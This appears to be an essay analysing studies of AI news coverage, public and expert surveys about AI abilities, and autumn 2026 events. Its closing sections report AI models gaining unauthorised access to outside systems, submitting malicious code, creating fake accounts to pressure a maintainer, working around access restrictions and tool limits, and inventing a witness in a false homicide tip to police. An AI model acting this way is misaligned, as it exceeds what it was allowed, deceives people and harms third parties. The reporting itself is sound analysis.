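Misleading stories such as those about the CAPTCHA test became well known partly because they were misleading, so they are a poor guide to what most readers see. Content analysis gives a broader picture. People or AI models code many articles by fixed rules, and researchers count the results. Some studies describe AI news as uncritical and others as negative. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things in different countries and years.

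### Industry as the main source

The best-known evidence that industry leads the coverage comes from Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting in six outlets: the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired (listed in Brennen, 2019, *Making Robots Public*).

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from smartphones to running shoes. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

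Later research reached similar conclusions. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a similar Canadian study and a review of 30 others, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". However, Nielsen also reports that many computer scientists complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how journalists cover today's models.

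### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, and their coding agreed closely. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Grand promises were rare. Journalists more often wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, and over half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings.

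The overall balance depends on the Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles. Of the Journal's articles, 58% stressed benefits. In the other two papers combined, 46% of articles stressed costs and 34% stressed benefits.

The choice of sources made an even larger difference. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether an article quoted people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers developing the product.

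| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This doesn't prove that quoting a developer makes a story positive. A reporter writing about a useful new product will call its maker, while one investigating a harm may call a former employee. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Journal.

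A cautious tone doesn't make coverage accurate either. At the end of June 2022, the Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations" of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. The article may have been fair about the systems of the day, but readers who took it as a forecast would have been badly misled, as with the talk of a plateau after GPT-5. About 90% of the articles focused on the present, and Vicsek and colleagues argue that such coverage can lead readers to expect little change.

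### Caution in North America

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024, so most appeared after ChatGPT's release. The North American outlets are the same three American dailies and Canada's Globe and Mail.

Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the moral of each story, summarized it in a few keywords and classified the tone. People checked the keywords for 100 articles and found at least 82% of each model's output relevant. North American stories stood out for keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", while stories elsewhere more often emphasized progress and cooperation.

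The models classified 33.1% of the North American articles as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Piper and Pearman's regression coefficients imply that about 25% of the North American articles were positive, compared with more than half in each of the other regions.

Piper and Pearman attribute most of North America's lead in cautionary morals to the generally negative tone of its news. They also sampled 4,000 articles that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else, and 40.8% of the North American ones were negative. When they adjusted for tone, the lead shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

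This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than those figures suggest. All the comparison articles came from a search for "AI", so they are not a random sample of the news. The tone question printed in the paper is about how a story presents AI. If the same question was used for the comparison articles, the 40.8% does not measure the general tone of North American news. The adjustment also partly removes what it is meant to explain, because a negative story is likely to have a cautionary moral.

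### Which risks make the news

Two studies by the same team looked only at harms. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out those that reported a negative effect of AI, summarise each effect and sort it into one of seven categories. GPT-4o sorted a test sample much as the researchers had.

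About 40% of the articles reported at least one harm. The percentages below are shares of those articles, and one article can count in several columns.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | AI failures and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | not among the highest |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | not among the highest |
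| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | not among the highest |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | not among the highest |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 21.4% |

In the United States, the harms that outlets covered also varied with their political leaning. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43.1% of their stories about harm, compared with 36.2% in left-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets covered social, economic and environmental harm more often, in 36.7% of their stories about harm, compared with 25.7% in right-leaning ones.

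Outlets could also cover the same category for opposite reasons, so someone who saw only the totals might think their readers shared a concern. Right-leaning outlets worried that governments would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would promote far-right content. On discrimination, the right-leaning stories included Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and the left-leaning stories included mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour.

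The second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 27 countries over the same period. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which here include loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%.

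The 16,312 articles came from a larger set of 42,853, so fewer than 3% of all the articles mentioned an existential risk. This doesn't fit well with the complaint that journalists are obsessed with killer robots, although a few prominent stories may leave a disproportionately strong impression. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) likewise found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal discussed societal and economic impacts most often.

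Both studies by Allaham and colleagues leave out most paywalled articles. In the six-country study, the team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it selected. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o agreed only moderately well with the human coders overall, so the team reported only six of its twelve categories. The broad ranking is probably sound, but small differences between countries or parties deserve little weight.

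### Negative and uncritical at once

Other counts help explain why researchers disagree about tone. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, the journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles from 2025 and found 498 about AI in Danish companies. They coded tone from headlines and subheadings only. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* is based on headlines alone.

The other two counts come from CARMA, a firm that sells media monitoring to communications departments. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (CARMA, 2026) summarises the results for 2025, and *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

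| Study | Coverage | Items | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, 2021–22 | 208 | 46% | 37% |
| Piper and Pearman | Four North American papers, 2022–24 | 2,832 | about 25% | 33% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 | 20,581 | 18% | 5% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish media on business, 2025 | 498 | 47% | 21% |
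| CARMA | 500 outlets in 37 markets, 2025 | 12,000 | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets in 45 markets, January to June 2026 | 6,006 | 47% | 28% |

Much of the variation between studies comes from what the researchers counted. Headlines are often neutral even when the article is not. Business news is more favourable to AI than general news, and in Denmark the trade press was more favourable still. Worldwide samples include many countries where coverage is favourable.

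The results also depend on the period studied. In CARMA's figures, the negative share of coverage more than doubled between 2025 and early 2026. Sanchis attributes this to stories about military use, cybercrime, lawsuits and jobs. CARMA added eight markets between the two reports, which may explain some of the increase but probably not most of it.

None of these figures measures whether journalists questioned what companies told them. For example, a developer might announce that its new model can break into hospital networks, and a newspaper might run an alarming story that quotes only the chief executive. Brennen and colleagues would have counted an industry announcement with an industry source. Piper and Pearman's models would probably have classified the story as negative, with a cautionary moral, and Allaham and colleagues would have filed it under malicious use. All of these classifications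 would be correct, but none would show that the negative story was also uncritical, or whether the developer's claim was true.

Executives can be the main commentators on AI without getting favourable coverage. In Sanchis's data, chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators on AI, and academics 14%. But 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs, and 52% of those articles were negative.

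Gloomy coverage can also rest on a company's basic assumptions. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found less hype than critics had claimed. All three papers compared AI to threats such as nuclear weapons, but they also presented its impact as unavoidable. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argued that this served large technology companies' interests, and that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology.

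These studies suggest that companies strongly influence which AI topics make the news, while how journalists cover those topics varies by country, outlet and year. The complaint about sources is still better supported than the complaint that coverage is mostly positive, which was more accurate in 2018 than it is now.

### How journalists explain their coverage

SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* collects explanations from people who report on AI or study the reporting. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, mainly blames speed. She says companies release models and features faster than newsrooms can cover them, and even a day's delay can hurt a story. Reporters have "moved on to the next new thing" before anyone can find out whether a product worked or people adopted it. Porto also says that large platforms influence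 what people see and push newsrooms to publish quickly.

Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute says that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and focus on big releases. Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, describes a "swarming effect", in which journalists see a subject all over their own social media feeds and assume that everyone is talking about it. He also defends part of the coverage, arguing that when company leaders say their products will put most people out of work, reporters have to ask them about it. In 2018, Brennen gave an economic reason, pointing to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting.

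These are informed opinions, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. There is evidence for the dependence on announcements, since CARMA found that positive coverage in 2025 rose around model launches, conferences and large investments, then fell back. Speed is also a convincing explanation for thin reporting on system cards. Anthropic now publishes its cards only weeks apart, so a reporter who spent a month on one could be writing about a model that was no longer the newest.

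Follow-up can still pay off, as it did when TIME pressed Google about government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What newsrooms have tried

The Constructive Institute in Aarhus runs AI Explorers, an 18-month programme for Danish journalists, which the foundation Industriens Fond funds. The first three fellows interviewed small and medium-sized companies in autumn 2025. Several companies wanted fewer stories about AI as a threat or a revolution and more about how businesses use it. The next three fellows, Vestergaard and colleagues, counted the articles described above and suggested quoting more kinds of people, checking companies' promises in practice, reporting on firms that do not use AI, and encouraging public debate about AI in companies.

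The programme has not yet shown that any of this changes coverage. The fellows' count covers 2025, before they made their suggestions, so it could be a baseline if someone repeats it.

Checking promises in practice is the most useful of the four suggestions for readers who want to know what AI can do. Quoting a wider range of sources would probably change the tone of articles, but wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, seven of the eight articles that quoted activists stressed downsides. Quoting an activist in a story about a blackmail test would make it more critical, but readers might still not learn that the testers had removed the model's other options.

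Warzel recommends that reporters concentrate on what AI can do now rather than on hypothetical futures. This would discourage them from repeating sales talk, but newspapers already covered AI this way in 2021 and 2022, and their readers got little warning of what was coming. Reporting how fast AI is changing, as well as what it can do now, would avoid both problems.

### A study of system cards and their coverage

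No published study appears to have systematically compared system cards with the news about them. Existing content analyses are a poor substitute because few of the articles they cover are about particular models. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles about AI from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. About 9% centred on language models. Of those, 82.5% mentioned ChatGPT and 2.5%, or roughly 40 articles, mentioned Claude.

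Research on economic news offers a template for studying AI coverage. In *Negativity and Misinformation*, Soroka and Wlezien (2026) compared unemployment figures with more than 20 years of transcripts from six American television broadcasters. They linked inaccurate coverage to a tendency to give bad news too much weight.

To study news coverage of system cards, researchers could start with every card the main developers published in a year, including those that attracted little notice. Before reading any of the coverage, they would list each card's main findings and the conditions a reader needs to know to understand them, such as whether the scenario was fictional, whether testers told the model to act as it did, and which version they tested. Two people would then independently code every article about those cards in a fixed set of outlets, coding the headlines separately.

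Researchers would first measure selection, the share of a system card's findings that reached any article. They would then measure how often articles that reported a finding included its conditions. For example, of 100 articles that mentioned a blackmail test, 80 might say that the scenario was fictional but only 30 that the model had no other way to object. Third, they would measure the direction of the errors, recording omissions that made a model look weaker or safer as well as those that made it look more dangerous. Otherwise, they would miss cases such as the neglected time-horizon result for GPT-5.

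A system card is a less reliable standard for judging coverage than an unemployment figure, because the company that sells the model writes it. A reporter who copied the mistaken risk rating from the Fable 5 summary would have matched the document and still been wrong. The researchers would therefore have to check each card and its coverage some months later against corrections, outside tests and incidents.

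## What the public believes AI can do, measured in surveys

Surveys about AI measure three things, and news stories often fail to distinguish them. Some questions are about what AI can do now, and anyone can compare the answers with test results. Others are about the future, so the answers can only be checked later. Many are about feelings, such as worry, trust or hope. In June 2026, for example, 40% of Americans said in a Pew Research Center survey that AI would harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). That answer is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what counts as harm, so no benchmark score could prove it wrong.

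People can think highly of AI's abilities and still not want it in their own work. For Anthropic's *Public Record* survey (2026), the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 how well AI could do each of 14 work tasks "today". For research, 75% said it was as good as humans or better, compared with 44% for service and support, the lowest-rated task. Yet even for research and data analysis, which respondents rated most highly, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs.

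The 75% is hard to check because "research" could mean finding a phone number or designing a drug trial. The question also referred only to "an AI tool or application", so people who knew only a free chatbot were rating a different product from those who used the best paid model. Anthropic counted the top three points of a five-point scale as "as good or better", so the figure probably combines people who think AI is about equal to humans with people who think it is far superior. The ranking of tasks is more informative than any single percentage.

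### "The AI expectations gap"

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Anthropic survey that compared US adults' views of AI's present and future abilities with those of Anthropic's own staff. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. Respondents were asked to judge what was technically possible, whether or not anyone would use AI that way.

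The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, but very different answers about the future and about how much time AI saves them.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
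| With AI, a task takes me a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The agreement about what AI can do now is perhaps the more surprising result, because Anthropic's employees work with frontier models every day and most of the public does not. It counts against the idea that Americans as a whole have a badly outdated view of AI. But Sacher and colleagues compared the two groups' opinions with each other, not with test results, so both groups could be wrong in the same way. The two groups may also have had different models in mind when they answered.

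Morning Consult, the polling company that surveyed the public, used an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to answer questionnaires online. It collected 16,395 completed questionnaires over several days, removed repeat participants, and weighted the rest by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. Weighting can correct for having too few older people in the sample, but not for the possibility that those who join online panels might know more about technology than those who don't. The sample also excludes adults who do not use the internet.

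The percentages make the public sound more decided than it was, because Sacher and colleagues excluded "don't know" answers when calculating them. Between 12% and 21% of adults gave that answer, depending on the question. The 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery are therefore 39% of adults who gave an opinion, or between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

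Anthropic's *Public Record* kept "don't know" answers in the total and the other survey excluded them, so readers cannot safely compare the two surveys' percentages. If 15% of people had no opinion, a result of 44% with those answers included would become 52% with them excluded, with no change in anyone's opinion.

Morning Consult asked the same questions of another 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any item. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. OpenAI had announced its progress on the Navier–Stokes problem nine days before the second survey began. The announcement may have changed some minds, but the survey cannot establish that.

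Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median adult's answers implied that US output would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. The model calculated these figures from answers about other things, such as how much time AI saves, so they are not people's own forecasts of growth. Only 3,259 adults, roughly three-fifths of those asked about 2030, answered every question the model needed. They may well have thought about AI more than the rest.

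### Anthropic's staff as a comparison group

According to Park's summary, Sacher and colleagues chose Anthropic's employees because they are among the people closest to the technology. They also said that the employees' answers were not the company's plans or its official forecast. Employees have seen more of what frontier models can do than almost anyone else, which is a good reason to take their expectations seriously.

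However, their experience is extremely unusual. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone who works like this could easily overestimate how quickly a hospital or a school will do the same.

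Anthropic's staff are also not neutral experts. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and employees may benefit financially if the company's technology succeeds. Some of them have previously overstated Mythos Preview's contributions to the company's research.

Answers about people's own jobs are also hard to compare because the jobs differ. A roofer who says AI could do 5% of his work by 2030 and a programmer who says it could do 80% of hers might agree completely about AI. To find out how much of the difference between 28% and 75% comes from beliefs about AI, researchers would need to compare Anthropic's programmers, lawyers and recruiters with people who do similar work elsewhere.

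The Nobel question avoids this problem because a scientific discovery is the same task for every respondent. The 52-point difference there is therefore the survey's best evidence of a real disagreement about future AI.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both American workers and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. They concluded that the two groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of the job market. This is plausible, but a survey taken once cannot show that the experience came first. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress.

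### China, the United States and the meaning of "ahead"

In June 2026 the British research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported that people in 11 of the countries saw China as the leader in AI. Majorities saw the United States as the leader only in the US, Japan, India and Vietnam. In Germany, 23% thought the US was ahead.

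Some of the coverage reported this belief as fact. The headline of Chen (2026), *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, presents a poll as evidence about the technology, and the article says that respondents "acknowledged" China's leadership. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) correctly says that the poll measured perception, not the technology, but also claims that a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries thought China was ahead. Chen gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40 per cent", which suggests that China was the most common answer there but not the majority answer.

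Later that month, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults a similar question and got nearly the opposite result, which it reported in *What Americans think about the global AI race*.

| Americans' answer, June 2026 | Public First | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| The US is ahead | 51% | 12% |
| China is ahead | 24% | 36% |
| About equal, not sure or no answer | 25% | 51% |

China's share was 36% in Pew's poll and 24% in Public First's. Pew's answer options cannot explain the gap, because half its sample chose "about equal" or "not sure", and without those options China's share could only have gone up. The wording differed slightly. Public First asked about capability and innovation, while Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. The samples differed too. Pew recruits its panel at random, so its figures are probably the better guide to American opinion. But a gap this large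 between two polls in the same month suggests that many Americans do not have a settled view.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of the technology, can help judge who was right. SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026), which covered the 2026 edition in April, two months before the polls, reported that America's lead had "all but evaporated". The Index's findings, which Digital Today describes in more detail, suggest several possible answers to the question.

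| What "ahead" could mean | Which country the AI Index found ahead |
|---|---|
| Best scores on benchmarks | They took turns at the top |
| Capital, infrastructure and AI chips | United States |
| Patents and research papers | China |
| Development of autonomous robots | China |

The evidence did not show that China clearly had the most capable models. In Pew's poll, 18% of Americans chose "about equal", which was a good answer based on the index's figures. The index probably did not take account of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only six days before the index came out. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from American companies, and the best Chinese models with open weights are some months behind. People who thought China had the best AI models were therefore probably wrong, but only by a small margin.

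In the week before the Public First poll came out, President Trump said the US was leading China "by a lot", which was also an exaggeration, at least about the models.

Many respondents may have been thinking of something else, such as Chinese factories installing robots or the fact that the most capable models anyone can download for free are Chinese. Either would be good evidence for saying that China is ahead. Constantin suggests that the public had absorbed headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models. Others may have answered according to how they feel about the two countries. In Pew's poll, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was more advanced, and party loyalty seems more likely than technical knowledge to explain that difference.

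Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to say China was ahead, at 36% of each group. Users were more likely than non-users to name the US (16% to 9%) and less likely to be unsure. This makes sense because using a chatbot teaches people what it can do, but not how it compares with one made in another country.

A pollster who wanted a checkable answer could ask which country the top-scoring model on a named test comes from. Few people would know, and "not sure" would probably be the most common answer. That result would reflect public knowledge more accurately than either of the June polls.

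### How people think chatbots work

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked a question with a much clearer right answer in an August 2025 poll with Tavern Research. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), which analyses the published data, reports that the poll covered 2,301 US adults and was weighted to represent the country. The poll asked what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. The most common answer, from 45% of people, was that it looks up an exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, so at most about a third chose the right answer.

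A language model composes its reply a small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from its training text. The people who chose the database had some reason to, because many chatbots also search the web and use what they find. The model still writes a new answer, though, and can get facts wrong even when the page it found was right.

This misunderstanding can make people trust AI too much. Someone who believes that a chatbot retrieves stored answers will expect it either to have the answer or to say that it doesn't, so they will have little reason to suspect that a court case it cites, complete with names and dates, never happened. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about such hallucinations in a national survey, alongside more general questions about AI's risks and benefits. The hallucination questions are useful because ordinary users are likely to encounter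 this fault.

The same misunderstanding can also make people underestimate AI. A chatbot that only looked up answers or followed a prewritten script could not prove a theorem that nobody had proved or find an unknown flaw in Firefox, so people who picture chatbots this way could reasonably dismiss reports of such results as hype. They would also struggle to make sense of the blackmail test, since a scripted model could have threatened the engineer only if someone at Anthropic had written the threat in advance.

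Still, knowing how a chatbot works is different from knowing what it can do. A programmer who has never heard of training data may judge an agent's code accurately because she checks it every day. Someone who can explain next-word prediction may still wrongly conclude that such a system could never do original mathematics. The Searchlight result shows that many people misunderstand how chatbots work, but it doesn't measure how often this leads them to misjudge a particular answer.

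Pollsters also have trouble keeping up with AI. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would one day solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years, had appeared the day before, so YouGov was asking people to predict something they could already have checked.

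None of these surveys scores people on how accurately they judge current models. A test that did so would have to name the task, the model and the standard for success. It would also need to include both difficult tasks that the best models do well and tasks they still sometimes get wrong, such as counting objects in a picture.

A single total would be misleading, however, because people with opposite misconceptions can get the same score. Suppose a quiz lists ten tasks, five of which a named model can do reliably. An enthusiast who says it can do all ten gets five right, and so does a sceptic who says it can do none. Researchers would need to report separately how often people credit the model with abilities it lacks and how often they fail to recognise abilities it has.

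### Experts and the public

The best-known comparison of expert and public views on AI is mainly about hopes for the future. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed US adults and AI experts in 2024 and found that the experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effects on jobs. Both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that governments would regulate it too loosely. The experts also disagreed among themselves, and male experts were more optimistic than female experts.

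Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports large differences between what experts and the public expect from AI. Asked about the next 20 years, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. For school education, the figures were 61% and 24%. On employment, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Among experts, 19% expected more jobs and 33% expected little change.

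The difference between the experts' answers and the public's does not show that the experts are right or that the public is ignorant. Nobody can check a 20-year forecast yet, and people who agree about what AI will do to schools can disagree about whether it is good. Knowing how to build a language model also gives someone no special knowledge of hospitals or the job market. Experts have an advantage on narrower questions, such as whether models will be able to complete longer programming tasks next year.

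The results also depend heavily on whom researchers count as an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for probabilities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. This group was much more varied than the employees of one AI company, and its expectations were more cautious.

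*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed a good deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A headline that gives only the median forecast, even accurately, therefore leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

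Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected to how it had presented a question that depended on what people would later judge to have happened. The institute revised both its report and the post. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rapid progress may expect nearly everyone on a future panel to agree on whether it happened, rather than 70% of them to say that it did.

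### Forecasts that have come due

In its second wave, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the AI proof came a little over 14 months after the survey closed.

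A 60% forecast is not wrong when the event happens. Forecasters often grade a prediction by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) from the probability and squaring the result. Lower scores are better.

score = (p − outcome)²

The median expert's score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But the score doesn't reflect how early the solution came. If an expert thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out at about 6% a year. She would have given only about a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the problems by 20 November 2026. By that measure, the timing should have surprised her considerably, even though she thought a solution by the end of 2040 was more likely than not.

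The Nobel question in the Anthropic survey may also have been settled early. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to meet that standard. If it counts, nine in ten of Anthropic's staff were right, and about six in ten of the Americans who gave an opinion in August were too sceptical. The question remains open if the discovery must be in physics, chemistry or medicine, the sciences the prizes cover.

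This result is one success for people who expected fast progress, and it doesn't prove that insiders are generally better forecasters. In an earlier project, the same institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Only some of those questions were about AI, so AI experts could have done better or worse than the overall result suggests.

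The panel keeps updating its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a wave of forecasts about METR's time horizon as well as AI's long-term effects. METR's measurements could settle the time horizon forecasts fairly soon, if METR can find tasks hard enough for the best models.

However, the forecasts that can be checked early give a biased picture. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be answered in 2026 only if it has already happened. Forecasters who correctly expected a breakthrough to take decades have to wait until the deadline to show that they were right. The first results will therefore tend to make forecasters look too cautious, even if their predictions as a whole eventually prove accurate.

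## Warnings, incidents and opinion polls in autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, Anthropic admitted that its models had misbehaved on real websites, and AI settled several famous problems in mathematics and computer science. Pollsters ask people how they feel about AI more often than what they think it can do, and polls from these months found most Americans worried about AI or its pace. The events may not explain that worry, because the best long-running series had reached its present level three years earlier, and pollsters rarely asked the same question before and after any of the events.

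### The September warnings

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. According to *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

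Hubinger's number is one well-informed person's judgement, not a test result, and it concerns systems that mostly do not exist yet. Hubinger rated current models as low-risk, but a reader who saw only the figure could easily think it applied to the chatbot they already use.

The warnings soon became part of a political argument. By 8 October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

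Anthropic was also reporting incidents outside its system cards. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case, which the company had missed in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

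The UK's AI Security Institute reported a different incident on 4 August. It had deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute said no harm resulted.

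### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October and described milder behaviour. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police identified themselves, and news coverage focused on their case.

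On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model's assignment was to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's account, reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

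The model wrote that it might have information about the case. It added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named the street given on the page, although the website contained no description of the killer. As in the CAPTCHA test, people had set up a situation that encouraged misbehavior, and the model made up the lie itself.

Anthropic and the police disagreed mainly about how to judge the facts. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier hacking incidents. It was right about the impact, since the police system marked the tip as spam and no detective acted on it. The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the damage, and that this did not make it less serious for an AI to present "fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge". The police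 were right that the conduct was serious. The AI had invented a witness to a murder, which Anthropic categorized much more blandly as submitting a "sensitive form".

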